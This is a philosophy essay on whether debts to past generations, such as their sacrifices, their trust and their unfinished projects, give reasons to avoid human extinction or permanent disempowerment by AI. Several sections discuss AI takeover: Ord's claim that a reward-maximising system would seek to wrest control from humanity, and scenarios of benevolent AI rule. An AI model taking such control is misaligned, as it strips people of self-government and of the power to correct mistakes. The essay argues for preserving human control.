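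Suppose instead that the neighbours take the million dollars into the garden and burn it for fun. There is still no agreement, but now the giver seems to have a serious complaint against them. The original neighbours look innocent largely because a new kitchen is worth having. So Kaczmarek and Beard seem to be right on the main point, that a sacrifice can give its beneficiaries reasons without their agreement. Those reasons seem strongest against pure waste and much weaker against using the gift for some other worthwhile purpose. A generation that let humanity end through carelessness would be like the neighbours who burn the money, while one that gave up having descendants in return for some great benefit to itself would be closer to the neighbours with the kitchen.

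### How much benefit is enough?

Finneron-Burns also found an ambiguity in what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Requiring Jeff to realise the full benefits of Michael's sacrifice is far too strict, because he would fail if he lived for thirty-nine of his forty years, or if he became a good schoolteacher when he could have cured cancer. But if the benefits need only exceed the cost, Jeff can start drinking after ten years and a day without wasting the sacrifice. By that standard, humanity may have made most of its ancestors' sacrifices worthwhile long ago.

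Kaczmarek and Beard reply that they don't need a cut-off, because worthwhileness is a matter of degree. A sacrifice becomes more worthwhile as more good comes of it, and the more worthwhile it becomes, the better. In an earlier version of the reply, they said that Finneron-Burns had misdescribed their claim. In the revised version, included in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Campbell and Torpman 2023), they "blush to admit" that the original paper was muddled on this point and say that Finneron-Burns was right to press them. It was muddled, because they wrote in one sentence that past sacrifices will be worthwhile "only if" future generations exist and have lives worth living, which sounds like a cut-off, and in the abstract that extinction would make past sacrifices "less morally worthwhile", which sounds like a matter of degree.

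They also separate how worthwhile a sacrifice is from what we must do about it. A reason to make a sacrifice more worthwhile becomes an obligation only when it is strong enough, which depends on at least three things: how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits our willingness to bear such burdens when we don't have to. The last factor is odd, since it seems to let selfish people off lightly, but the general approach is sensible. It explains why the schoolteacher has done nothing seriously wrong: becoming a cancer researcher would have meant giving up the life he wanted, and Michael's sacrifice had already achieved a great deal.

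The same reasoning weakens Kaczmarek and Beard's case against extinction. Suppose a doctor in 1900 gave up ten years of her life to develop a treatment that has since added a million years to other people's lives. If humanity ended tomorrow, each year she gave up would still have produced a hundred thousand, whereas Michael got only a third of a year in return for his ten because of Jeff's drinking. It would be a pity if the treatment did no more good, but nobody would say that the doctor's sacrifice had been wasted. Michael's example made the principle attractive, but his sacrifice was almost totally wasted, and any complaint the doctor had would be much slighter than his.

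The past contains many people like the doctor, and perhaps their slight complaints add up to a serious one, but not everyone the argument is meant to persuade can add them up. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Finneron-Burns follows, only individuals' objections count against a principle, so slight complaints from a million people don't combine into a serious one. The worthwhileness argument therefore works best for sacrifices whose benefits are still mostly in the future. Someone who gave up a career to work against nuclear war, mainly for the sake of future centuries, would lose nearly everything she worked for if humanity ended next year. Her complaint would be much like Michael's. But such people are mostly recent, and there are far fewer of them than there are farmers, doctors and soldiers.

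### Is it good for anyone to exist?

In the liver case, the benefit goes to Jeff. If extinction wastes past sacrifices in the same way, someone would miss out on a benefit, and Finneron-Burns asks who that could be. Humanity as a whole might benefit by lasting longer. But if only how long humanity lasts matters, one person who lived for two billion years would benefit humanity more than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years, which is hard to believe.

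Kaczmarek and Beard agree that this would be absurd, but deny that humanity's good has to be a matter of how long it survives. They cite the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines each generation dying and vanishing without a trace before the next is born. The species would survive indefinitely, but without history, traditions or relationships between parents and children. This is a fair answer, though they give it little weight because they prefer the other candidate.

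The other candidate is the people who would live in the future. They would benefit by coming into existence and having good lives, which philosophers call an existential benefit. Finneron-Burns thinks Kaczmarek and Beard assume such benefits without support, and so beg the question against the people they hope to convince. In earlier work she argued that existence isn't one of a person's interests. People must exist to have interests, so we don't disadvantage anyone by not creating them.

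Some philosophers resist this by treating non-existence as equal in value to a life that is neither good nor bad, which would make it worse than a happy life. Beard and Kaczmarek reject that approach in their separate paper. Almost everything we do affects who will exist later, so if failing to create people made them worse off, almost any principle of action would burden someone. Finneron-Burns pointed out that even everyday activities would then be wrong. Drawing on Parfit, Beard and Kaczmarek say that a happy life can be good for the person who has it without being better for them than never existing. They also argue that contractualists have no good reason to ignore the interests of possible people.

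The worthwhileness argument doesn't need that stronger claim. It assumes that future people's lives would be good for them, but not that they have any claim to be created. The complaint belongs to the past people whose sacrifices would achieve less. Someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim can agree with all of this, so Kaczmarek and Beard have a good defence against the narrow charge of begging the question.

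There is a persuasive argument against the view that existence cannot be good for anyone. Nearly everyone thinks that creating a child who would live in constant agony would be bad for that child, even though the child would not otherwise have been better off. If a life can be bad for someone in this way, it seems arbitrary to deny that a life can be good for someone in the same way.

Their other argument, from gratitude, is less so. Many people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who disobeyed orders rather than risk firing nuclear weapons during false alarms. A nuclear war would have changed who was later born, so most younger people can't say it would have left them worse off. Kaczmarek and Beard infer that these people must be grateful for an existential benefit. But you can admire Petrov, be thankful for what he did for your parents, and be glad to be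 alive, without thinking he did you a favour by causing you to exist.

Even if existence can be a benefit, it may not be the kind that makes a sacrifice more worthwhile. Suppose Jeff stays sober for forty years and could have three happy children, but prefers not to. If existential benefits count, he is failing to realise a large part of the good that Michael made possible, perhaps more than two hundred years of happy life. Yet it's very hard to believe that he wrongs Michael by remaining childless. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that he wrongs Michael slightly, and that his freedom to decide about parenthood easily outweighs this. But the argument against a peaceful extinction depends on the claim that failing to create people can waste a sacrifice, and someone who thinks Jeff does Michael no wrong at all will reject that claim.

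Responses to this case may depend on views about neutrality. Someone who holds only that we have no duty to create happy people can still agree that Jeff's children would have been a good result of Michael's gift. But people who accept neutrality as a claim about goodness will probably deny that the children could have made the gift more worthwhile. So the argument can persuade people who accept the No Complainants Claim, but not everyone who doubts that we should care about creating happy people.

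Kaczmarek and Beard close their reply by suggesting how a future that nobody is obliged to create could come to matter morally. People can see that such a future would be wonderful without thinking they have a duty to bring it about. If the thought inspires them to make sacrifices for it, others may then wrong them by letting it disappear. Promises also turn something optional into something owed, just as nobody has to help a friend move house until they have said they will. Unlike a promise, though, a sacrifice would bind people other than the one who makes it. This brings back the question of agreement, where it seemed right that the sacrifice gives others a reason not to waste it, though often not a very strong one.

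Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is still studying whether we have an obligation to our ancestors to preserve the species, according to her staff page at Western University.

### Lives not worth living, and lives under someone else's control

*Why prevent human extinction?* calls Finneron-Burns's critique convincing and gives a case where an extra value conflicts with the welfare of future people. If every future life were just barely not worth living, extinction would presumably be better. If those lives were improved one at a time until all were just barely worth living, continuing would presumably be better than extinction. Partway through, there might be 499,999 slightly good lives and 500,001 slightly bad ones. Total welfare would be a little below zero, but if humanity's survival has some extra value of its own, that value could make this future better than extinction. The paper finds this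 implausible and argues that it can be avoided only by arbitrarily restricting when the extra value counts.

This is a more serious problem for people who value humanity's survival for its own sake than for Kaczmarek and Beard. A sacrifice becomes more worthwhile only if good comes of it, and a future that contains more bad than good is not a good result. Kaczmarek and Beard can therefore say, without adding an arbitrary restriction, that our ancestors' sacrifices give us no reason to prolong such a future.

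They can say this because the account ties the duty so closely to the good in people's lives. For the same reason, it doesn't matter on this account who is in control. Suppose Jeff can't stop drinking on his own, and his sister takes over his life. She locks up the wine, manages his money and decides where he lives and whom he sees, and he has forty fairly happy years. If we count only years and happiness, Michael's sacrifice is as worthwhile as it would have been if Jeff had run his own life. We might object that a life under his sister's control is worse, so less good has come of the gift. Control would then matter, but only as one part of a good life, and enough health or happiness could make up for losing it. Michael may have hoped that Jeff would run his own life again, but Kaczmarek and Beard don't think that the benefactor's hopes determine what the beneficiary owes.

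## An inheritance held in trust: Toby Ord's argument

Jeff received one gift from one man, but everyone alive has received far more from people they never met, including language, farming, medicine and law. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's whole future, suggests that this inheritance gives us a reason to protect that future. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is most convinced by arguments from the welfare of present and future people, but a short passage in the book argues that we would fail our ancestors if we let an existential catastrophe happen, so neglecting the risk might wrong them as well as our descendants.

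In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord points out that nobody could have made even a crude iron shovel if each generation had needed to learn everything afresh. Ten thousand generations built up what we have, and nearly all of those people are dead, so we can't repay them. Ord thinks we could fail them in several ways. We could fail to build the just world they hoped for. We could betray the trust they placed in us, as their heirs, to preserve their legacy and pass it on. We would also fail in "any duty we had" to do for later generations what earlier ones did for us. The word "any" leaves open whether there is such a duty.

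These ideas don't always apply to the same people. Someone who drained a marsh purely for profit had no hopes for posterity and trusted nobody, but later farmers still benefit from the drained land. Kaczmarek and Beard's worthwhileness argument wouldn't cover this person either, because it requires a great sacrifice, but a duty to pay benefits forward might.

### Does losing control count as an existential catastrophe?

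Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, the range of futures still open to us. Extinction is one example. Another is a "world in chains", in which people survive but lose nearly every future worth having, because they live under a global totalitarian government that has the technology to stop any opposition from forming.

The rulers in that example are human. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book, deals with AI. Ord argues there that a sufficiently capable system, built to maximise its reward, would have a motive to "wrest control of the future from humanity". He also worries about systems whose designers only partly succeed in giving them human values. He lists "the disempowerment of With Folded Hands" among the ways this could go terribly wrong, referring to a Jack Williamson story in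 which robots keep people safe by forbidding them to do almost anything. The people in the story are alive and well looked after, so Ord's claim about failing our ancestors covers at least some cases in which humanity survives but loses control. It comes closer than the other arguments to addressing disempowerment directly.

A permanent loss of control might not always qualify. Suppose AI systems let people pursue science, art and family life freely and kept only the final say on a few large questions. Most good futures might then remain open. Ord has a partial answer, because he describes humanity's potential as what people can achieve through their own combined actions, and people don't achieve the benefits that machines provide for them. But his definition depends on how much potential is lost, so a mild form of disempowerment might not meet it.

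Ord's use of "humanity" causes a different problem. He says the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. AI successors that could tell right from wrong might therefore carry humanity's potential forward after the last human had died, and it would be hard to say on Ord's terms that we had failed to pass on what we inherited.

### Partners who never meet

Ord borrows the idea of cooperation between generations from Edmund Burke, the politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Burke called society a partnership in science, art and virtue. He included the dead and the unborn among the partners because even many generations can't complete such work. Ord infers that we may have duties to our grandparents as well as to our grandchildren.

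Burke wanted to defend inherited institutions against people who hoped to redesign them. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, keeps Burke's idea of society as a partnership but drops most of his deference to inherited institutions. Dees thinks society is more like a marriage than a shared medical practice, in that one of its aims is to continue. Doctors will dissolve a practice when it no longer serves their purposes, but a married couple also want the marriage itself to last, because each can take on long and difficult projects only by relying on the other's support.

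This partnership doesn't directly give us a reason against extinction, because Dees is writing about national societies and says that the world is not such a partnership, at least not yet. On this account, even modern Italy is only casually related to ancient Rome. To extend the partnership to the whole species, we would have to show that people who shared no country, language or government can still be partners. Ord's example of the shovel helps a little, since techniques like ironworking spread between peoples who had little else in common. It shows that we have benefited from strangers, but it doesn't settle whether we are their partners.

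Annette Baier's view is less contractual. Ord opens the chapter containing his argument with a passage from Baier, whose essay *The Rights of Past and Future Persons* (1981) treated duties to the dead and to the unborn together. In the passage, she describes our crucial moral role as that of members of a community that spans generations and understands the future as growing out of the past. On this view, people are heirs from the beginning, rather than individuals who start without ties and later take on obligations to their ancestors, and looking after what they inherit is part of living well as heirs.

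Some African philosophers connect ancestors with posterity more directly. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu held that the most pressing duty to the ancestors is to look after the land so that later generations receive it in good condition. Kevin Behrens, in *Moral Obligations Towards Future Generations in African Thought* (2012), develops the idea that we should be grateful to our ancestors for preserving the environment and should show that gratitude by preserving it for others. In many African traditions the ancestors remain members of the community, so the debt is owed to someone who still exists. But people can also be grateful to someone who no longer exists, so a person who doesn't share this belief could still accept Behrens's reasoning. Wiredu and Behrens were concerned with land and the environment, but the same reasoning would cover other things our ancestors preserved for us,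 perhaps including self-government.

### What they hoped for and what they entrusted to us

Ord has in mind our ancestors' hopes for peace, justice and knowledge. He quotes Seneca, who wrote in about AD 65 that one lifetime was too short to study the heavens, and that people would one day be amazed at how little his generation had known.

The passage is moving, but a hope doesn't bind other people just because the person who had it is dead, as the grandmother's wish for a great-grandchild showed. Past people also hoped for incompatible things. Many medieval Christians looked forward to the Last Judgement, which would have ended human history. And some ancestral hopes could come true under AI rule, since AI systems might end war and share wealth more fairly than any government has. Whether that would fulfill our ancestors' hopes depends on whether they wanted a just world or wanted people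 to build one. Seneca, at least, wanted his descendants to make their own discoveries.

Trust can support a stronger duty, because a trustee looks after property for someone else, while an heir owns what she receives and may spend it all. To show that we would betray our ancestors' trust, Ord must establish that they left things partly for people other than us. Finneron-Burns would object that nobody alive agreed to be a trustee, but taking possession of something can create the duty without an agreement. Suppose a farmer dies and leaves a store of seed, with a note saying that it is for everyone who will ever work the land. The next farmer has promised nothing, but if she eats all the seed, she has taken what was not wholly hers. Most family savings are not like the seed, but public libraries, national parks and constitutions are, because their founders usually meant them for indefinitely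 many generations.

Self-government is one of the things that past people left in trust, and here the argument supports human control quite directly. The suffragettes, the campaigners against colonial rule, and the Chartists, who demanded votes for working men in Victorian Britain, wanted people to have a say in how they were ruled, and they wanted this for later generations too. Trustees who permanently handed an estate to a manager whom nobody could dismiss would be giving away something they were supposed to keep, even if the beneficiaries received a larger income. A generation that gave AI systems irrevocable control of government would similarly fail the people who won the vote. Ord does not take the argument this far, and it applies only to those of the dead who worked for self-government, since many others lived under kings and emperors and thought this was right.

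Ord adds that extinction would destroy every cathedral, poem and cultural tradition that we might have reason to preserve. This is a weaker reason to avoid disempowerment, since AI systems might look after the cathedrals better than we do, and disempowered people could still sing and worship. A tradition of political argument would suffer more, because it is hard to sustain when nothing depends on who wins.

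### Paying a debt to someone else

When Ord's daughter was born, he saw how much his parents had done for him. He thanked them and apologised that he could never repay them. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that they told him children don't repay their parents but pass on what they received. Philosophers call this indirect reciprocity, in which one person helps a second, who then helps a third instead of repaying the first.

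Helping one person can settle a debt to another if the creditor asks for it. If you owe your uncle £500 and he tells you to give it to his daughter, paying her settles your debt to him. Ancestors who worked for posterity may have made a similar request, at least implicitly, and if they did, we owe it to them to help later generations.

Alternatively, we might think of the generations as members of a scheme, like parents in a babysitting circle. A couple who have had six free evenings because the Khans babysat for them can do their share by babysitting for the Lees. If they leave the circle without babysitting for anyone, they are unfair to everyone who has taken a turn. A generation that used up its inheritance would be unfair in the same way to all the earlier generations that had passed theirs on.

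Dees appeals only to consistency. No generation should impose on another an obligation it would refuse to fulfil itself, so people who think their predecessors ought to have left them a decent world must be willing to leave one to their successors. The sacrifices need not be equal. Those who fought the Second World War gave up far more than their children had to, but the children should be willing to do as much if a similar threat arises. This principle is sensible, but it is a weak basis for a duty to the dead, because someone who expected nothing of earlier generations could consistently leave nothing to later ones.

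The political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that receiving a benefit creates any duty to pass it on. In *Justice as Reciprocity* (1979), he imagined being offered a toffee apple out of the blue, accepting it and enjoying it. He could not see that this gave him even the slightest obligation to provide toffee apples to other people. By the same reasoning, inheriting a civilisation may not oblige us to provide one to others.

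The difference in size between a toffee apple and civilisation can't fully answer Barry's objection, because if a stranger gave him a million pounds with no strings attached, he might not have to give a million pounds to anyone else. The circumstances of the gift matter more. Suppose the stranger hands him a bag of twelve toffee apples and says they are for the queue. Or suppose that visitors to a fair have always bought an apple for whoever is behind them, and Barry got his apple that way. If he eats it and walks off, he has behaved a little shabbily. Much of our inheritance is like the apple at the fair, because our parents and teachers were passing on what other people had given them. Barry's objection refutes the claim that we must pass on every benefit we enjoy, but it leaves room for a duty that depends on what the giver intended or on a practice from which we have gained.

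The earliest humans had no human predecessors to repay, so what they did for their children was either a gift or a duty of some other kind. This is a problem for anyone who tries to derive all our duties to posterity from what we have received. Ord can accept this point because he has other reasons for protecting the future.

Robert Nozick objected to the idea that people owe something for benefits they never requested. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the neighbourhood with music and stories. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening. He also said that someone may not give you a book and then take your money to pay for it.

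We didn't ask for our inheritance either, but most of it is harder to do without than music through the window. George Klosko, a later defender of fairness, argues that people can owe a contribution towards goods they did not ask for if those goods are indispensable to an acceptable life, since we can presume that everyone wants them. Writing and vaccines seem to qualify, and few people would give them up to be free of the debt. Nozick is also more convincing about what the neighbours may force you to do than about what you ought to do. Someone who enjoyed the music all year and then refused to take a turn might be within their rights but still have treated the others badly. Ord's argument needs only a modest moral reason of this kind.

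A further difficulty affects the argument against extinction much more than the argument against disempowerment. A duty to pass something on normally assumes that there is somebody to receive it. If a reading club requires you to give the book to the next person on the list, and the list is empty, you don't have to recruit readers. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the last generation could likewise say that it had nobody to pass its inheritance to. Ord might answer that the people who created the inheritance would be dismayed, but then he would be relying on their hopes.

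If people survived under AI rule, there would be later generations, and we could ask whether we had given them what our predecessors gave us. The non-identity problem wouldn't apply, because the complaint would come from those predecessors and not from later people who might owe their existence to the takeover. Indirect reciprocity therefore gives a better reason to avoid disempowerment than to avoid a peaceful extinction, although Ord presents it as a reason against both.

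The case for preserving human control again depends on what particular benefactors were trying to do, because that determines what we have to pass on. The people who fought for the vote were not trying to produce a certain amount of benefit, and a generation that inherits the vote but leaves its children only a generous pension has not passed on what those people gave. If we owe only a certain amount of benefit, AI systems might more than meet the obligation, by providing later generations with more health, knowledge and wealth than any human government could.

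### Do people feel indebted to the past?

In *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation* (2019), the psychologists Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin tested whether thinking about past generations makes people feel that they owe something to future ones. Earlier experiments had mostly used pretend generations, with participants imagining that they ran a fishing company and were deciding how much of the stock to leave for the next chief executive, but Watkins and Goodwin asked about real generations. They ran five online experiments with more than 1,500 Americans, according to Dolan (2020), in *Reflecting on past generations’ sacrifices doesn’t appear to make people more willing*. They recruited participants through a website for small paid tasks, so the sample did not represent the country. Some participants wrote about sacrifices that past generations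 had made, while a comparison group wrote about fashion or musical tastes.

BPS Research Digest's *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (2019) describes three of the experiments. In one, 200 people did the writing task, reported how grateful they felt to past generations and how obligated to future ones, and then rated the importance of twelve social and political issues. Those who had written about sacrifice felt more gratitude and obligation, but rated environmental issues no more important than the other participants did. A second experiment added a group who wrote about past generations' failure to make sacrifices, and asked all participants whether they would give money or pay more tax to help the environment. Writing about sacrifice did not significantly affect their answers. In another experiment, some participants wrote specifically about the Second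 World War. They felt more grateful and rated their own generation as less worthy, but did not feel significantly more obligated to future people.

Across their experiments, Watkins and Goodwin concluded that reflecting on sacrifice increases felt obligation through gratitude. Watkins told Dolan that the effects on gratitude and obligation were "big and robust", but that the effect on willingness to make sacrifices was very small and somewhat inconsistent. *The role of gratitude in motivating intergenerational environmental stewardship* (2020) reports seven studies in which more grateful people felt more responsible for future generations.

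Feeling responsible may still affect what people do. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, call the earlier experiments inconclusive. In a preregistered experiment with 3,175 Americans, they compared several ways of making people feel responsible for the future, drawing partly on Watkins and Goodwin's work. Taking all their studies together, they found that a sense of responsibility to future generations predicted various measures of environmentally friendly behaviour.

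None of this can establish that we owe future people anything. People often feel obligations they don't have, as when a free lunch from a salesman makes them feel they should buy something. The experiments do suggest that ordinary people, and not just philosophers, connect gifts from the past with duties to the future, so anyone whose theory finds no connection should explain why people see one. The wartime result is a problem for Ord's argument, though. If gratitude made people aware of a real debt, we would expect the most famous sacrifices of the last century to have the strongest effect. Perhaps people feel more indebted for sacrifices they have thought of themselves, or perhaps feeling unworthy weakens the effect.

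The reluctance to pay is weak evidence about whether the duty exists, because people neglect many duties they acknowledge. It matters more to anyone who hopes that gratitude will persuade the public to give up the benefits of a risky AI system. That sacrifice could be much larger than a green tax, and these experiments did not test whether people would make it.

### Should the dead have a say?

In his 1791 reply to Burke, Thomas Paine rejected "the manuscript-assumed authority of the dead". He called the dead and the unborn nonentities and asked what rule could let one control the other for ever. Thomas Jefferson compared each generation to a separate nation, which may bind itself by majority vote but has no more right to bind its successors than to bind foreigners. If the dead can't make our laws, it is hard to see how they could forbid us to hand the future over to machines.

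Dees concedes most of this. On this account, we owe our ancestors' projects consideration but not obedience. We should find out whether a project is still worthwhile before we abandon it, and we shouldn't keep it going merely because earlier people spent so much on it. Space exploration, for example, deserves to continue while it produces results. If we think carefully and decide that an inherited tradition no longer serves us, we may give it up, but we should not "merely let it slide out of existence".

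Though weak, this duty would apply to one way people might lose control to AI. A society might neglect self-government by handing over one decision after another because each step was convenient, without ever asking whether it wanted to stop governing itself. A society that instead debated the question for years and then voted to put AI systems permanently in charge would have done everything Dees requires. Yet the vote seems to call for more than careful thought, because nobody could reverse it, whereas people whose grandparents stopped going to church are free to start again.

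Jefferson's principle gives a firmer answer. If no generation may bind the next, then none may vote away the next one's power to govern itself. Jefferson also held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", which is a right to use another person's property without damaging it. So even people who reject the authority of the dead have a good reason to oppose permanent disempowerment, although this reason concerns future people, not past ones. A duty to preserve human control also would not put the dead in charge, because the living would have to pass on the power to decide but could use it to overturn everything their ancestors believed.

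The dead also disagreed among themselves. They include slaveholders and the people they enslaved, and we can't honour the wishes of both. Dees's ancestor Thomas Jones served the Confederacy in the American Civil War as a wheelwright in a Texan cavalry regiment. Dees feels some respect for Jones, and some shame, but sees no reason to carry on any tradition that Jones might have handed down. On this view, we owe nothing to a bad cause, however much people gave up for it.

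A critic could reply that the wishes of the dead now add nothing to the argument. If we continue only the projects we think are good, we could just appeal to the value of those projects without mentioning the dead. Wishes can still matter when there are several good options. A town that could spend a bequest on either a school or a park has a reason to build the school if the donor asked for one. But a consideration that only breaks ties would not count for much in a decision about the future of humanity.

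Obligations based on what past people gave us are harder to dismiss than obligations based on what they wanted. Later generations gained a great deal from the work of enslaved people, who received almost nothing for it, so if we owe anything to the past, we surely owe it to them. Many of them wanted above all not to live at the mercy of a master. Their wish counts against leaving later people under rulers they can never remove, even kind ones. Dees warns that Confederate soldiers were also sure of their cause, and that we may be just as wrong about ours. If we are, later people will need the power to correct our mistakes, which they would not have if we had permanently given up control.

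### Repairing what past people did

Ord also thinks that past people's failings may give us duties to the future. Humans have polluted the planet, changed its climate and destroyed ecosystems. Some groups have persecuted others, seized their land and tried to exterminate them. If humanity ended now, he says, we would lose our last chance to make amends.

The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen objects that duties of this kind do not require humanity to continue. That seems right for most wrongs between people. Suppose the last generation returned stolen land, compensated the descendants of those who lost it, and then died out peacefully. It would have left no victim uncompensated. *Responding to historical injustices* considers the Conquest of the Desert, the nineteenth-century campaign in which Argentina's army took land from Indigenous peoples. It argues that Argentines today have a duty of redress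 because they inherited the "public evils" the campaign left behind, whether or not they identify with the community that carried it out. This fits Ord's picture of an inheritance, since an heir who accepts an estate normally has to settle its debts. But these evils should be removed because they harm people now and will harm people later, and they could not harm anyone if humanity died out.

Ord has a better case when the damage is to nature. Pollution would go on harming animals after the last human had died, and restoring an ecosystem can take longer than a lifetime. If we ought to repair the damage, some people have to be alive to do it. But this would give humanity a reason to survive only until the repair was finished, and machines might be able to finish it without us.

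Some ways of repairing past wrongs depend on who carries them out. AI rulers could return land to the descendants of people who had lost it, perhaps more fairly than any parliament would, but they could not apologise on behalf of the nation that took it. The nation's citizens could still apologise, but they could not decide to give anything back or guarantee that nobody would take it again.

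## A relay race over many lifetimes: finishing what the dead began

Past people also left behind work that they couldn't finish. An astronomer who spent forty years recording the positions of stars may have enjoyed the work and cared little what anyone did with her catalogue. She made no great sacrifice and left no instructions. But she was contributing to a project larger than her own career, and that project will stop if humanity ends. Some philosophers think this is a reason to avoid extinction, whether or not we owe her anything.

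Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, illustrates the idea with a relay race. In an ordinary relay, only one runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins. Knutzen imagines a race so long that it takes vast numbers of runners and several lifetimes. The people who ran the early legs die before the team wins and never learn that it has. Knutzen thinks they still share in the win, because their legs mattered as much to the result as the last one did.

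If nobody runs the final leg, the early runners will have run just as fast, but they won't have helped to win anything. The argument doesn't depend on whether this is bad for them, which is the old question of posthumous harm. Someone who has never run can still want the team to win. Knutzen thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because they would make our own small efforts count.

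### Bennett's preference

The idea goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *On maximizing happiness* (1978). Bennett held that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then suffer, but he did not think that the happiness of merely possible people gives us a reason to create them. On that view a peaceful extinction might seem unobjectionable, yet Bennett wanted humanity to go on. In passages that Knutzen quotes, he called human history a "biological and spiritual adventure" and thought it would be a shame if it stopped soon, because it included "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". He mentioned a possible duty to finish important business, but ultimately treated his attitude as a personal preference with no principle behind it.

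Knutzen tries to turn the preference into an argument. People have begun some projects whose goals would be worth reaching, and later people could take them further. If humanity ended soon, these projects would stop short, and that would be bad even if it left nobody worse off. So extinction would be bad for a reason unrelated to how many happy lives it prevents. Unlike Kaczmarek and Beard's similarly named Unfinished Business Account, this unfinished-projects argument doesn't require anyone to have made a sacrifice.

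People who accept neutrality can accept this argument, since it doesn't depend on extra happy lives having value. But Knutzen is inclined to think that creating a happy person benefits that person. He thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would leave work unfinished, and probably also because of the lost welfare.

### Science and art

The argument applies only to projects with a goal. Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. We may never reach that goal, because nature may not be fully comprehensible or our minds may be too limited, but we can tell that Einstein got further than Newton. Art seems to have no such goal. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Painters have made wonderful things since the caves were painted, but they haven't brought painting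 closer to completion. Knutzen allows that art might contribute to a project that does have a goal, such as understanding human nature better.

Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation value, the value of keeping something going, from progress value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. A society that performed Bach beautifully for a million years without making another discovery would have plenty of perpetuation value but no progress value. There is little wrong with such a society on Scheffler's account of why extinction would be bad, which emphasises preserving what people already value, but a lot wrong with it on Knutzen's.

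We have a reason to finish what the dead began only if reaching the goal is worth something in itself. If a vain king dies when a hundred-foot statue of him is half built, nobody has any reason to finish it.

Knutzen also gives justice a limited role, because he thinks it matters only on the assumption that humanity continues. Making sure everyone has enough to eat may be more important than launching another space probe, but it isn't a reason to keep humanity going, since nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

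This restriction makes sense for extinction, the only outcome Knutzen discusses. But if people survived under AI rule, their society could still be just or unjust, and disempowerment would cut short the long effort to build societies whose members govern themselves. So the argument may apply to more projects in the case of disempowerment than in the case of extinction.

### Progress that makes nobody better off

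Knutzen thinks science matters both because it improves people's lives and because it makes humanity's future more meaningful. A utilitarian could say that only the first reason counts. Knutzen starts from Susan Wolf's work on meaning in individual lives. Parents want their child's life to have meaning, but not as much meaning as possible at the expense of everything else, so meaning is only part of what is good for the child.

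He then applies the idea to history. Suppose that a million years from now, physical limits have ended cultural progress. People still have friends, make art and marvel at the quantum world, so their lives are full of meaning. But nobody will ever discover anything important again, and in that sense their future is less meaningful than ours.

To separate this from welfare, Knutzen asks us to imagine that scientific progress leaves people no better off. He thinks it would obviously still be meaningful for them to find a unified theory of all physical forces. We can also imagine choosing between two futures with the same average quality of life. In one, 200 billion people live and science barely advances. In the other, 100 billion people live and science gets as far as it can. Anyone who cares only about total welfare must choose the first, but it seems at least reasonable to choose the second.

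These examples are a little hard to trust, because physicists would be delighted by a unified theory and it takes some effort to imagine the discovery without the delight. Knutzen also leaves open whether "meaningful", a word philosophers normally apply to individual lives, can describe history as a whole. Still, people often want to know things that won't make them any happier, such as whether a great-grandfather was a murderer, so it isn't strange to want humanity to make discoveries that won't make anyone happier.

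### After the finish

The value in Knutzen's argument is bounded, unlike the value of adding happy lives, since there could always be more of those. Once a team has won a race, its members gain nothing by running another lap. Similarly, if people completed science in the year 3000, the argument would give them no reason to survive until 3001, unless they had taken up other projects worth finishing. It would also give no reason to regret human extinction if human beings had never begun any project with a goal.

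That looks like a serious defect, because it would surely be terrible if humanity ended in 3001. Knutzen replies that his reason is one among several, and that others can explain what it leaves out. This is fair, and the limit even has an advantage. If only total welfare counts, a large enough future population can outweigh anything, but the value of finishing physics doesn't depend on how many people there are. That makes it easier to weigh against what the living would have to give up.

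The limit is a bigger problem if AI speeds up research. If AI systems could complete most of science in thirty years, this reason for humanity to continue might last only thirty years. People could begin new projects, but Knutzen's argument covers only projects that are already "up and running", so it gives us no reason to survive for the sake of projects nobody has thought of yet.

The relay analogy is also misleading because a team that stops a hundred metres short loses, and its early runners have no success to share in. If physics stopped today, we would still have relativity and quantum mechanics, and everyone who contributed to them would share in that achievement. Past physicists are more like the doctor whose treatment had already saved many lives than like Michael, whose sacrifice Jeff almost completely wasted.

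### Owing it to the earlier runners

In Knutzen's argument, the past matters only because it determines which projects are under way. The argument does not rest on duties to the dead. In a note, he mentions the view that we should preserve humanity out of gratitude for past sacrifices, or to make them worthwhile, but he is sceptical that such backward-looking reasons explain why extinction would be bad. Readers who accept those reasons can add his to them.

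Suppose there are two half-built telescopes that would answer the same question equally well, and we can afford to finish one. Astronomers who died thirty years ago gave their careers to one. A government department started the other last spring and has already lost interest. Knutzen's argument gives us no reason to prefer the dead astronomers' telescope. If we owed the astronomers something, we would have a reason to finish theirs, and abandoning it would be a waste and would also wrong them.

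It is less clear where such a debt would come from. It might come from fairness, as in the babysitting circle, since a runner who takes the baton and then quits lets down everyone who ran before. A doctoral student who takes over a dying supervisor's experiment and drops it for no good reason is like that runner, but most people benefit from science without ever having taken over anyone's work. At most, they have a duty not to stop those who want to continue that work, which is still enough to count against extinction.

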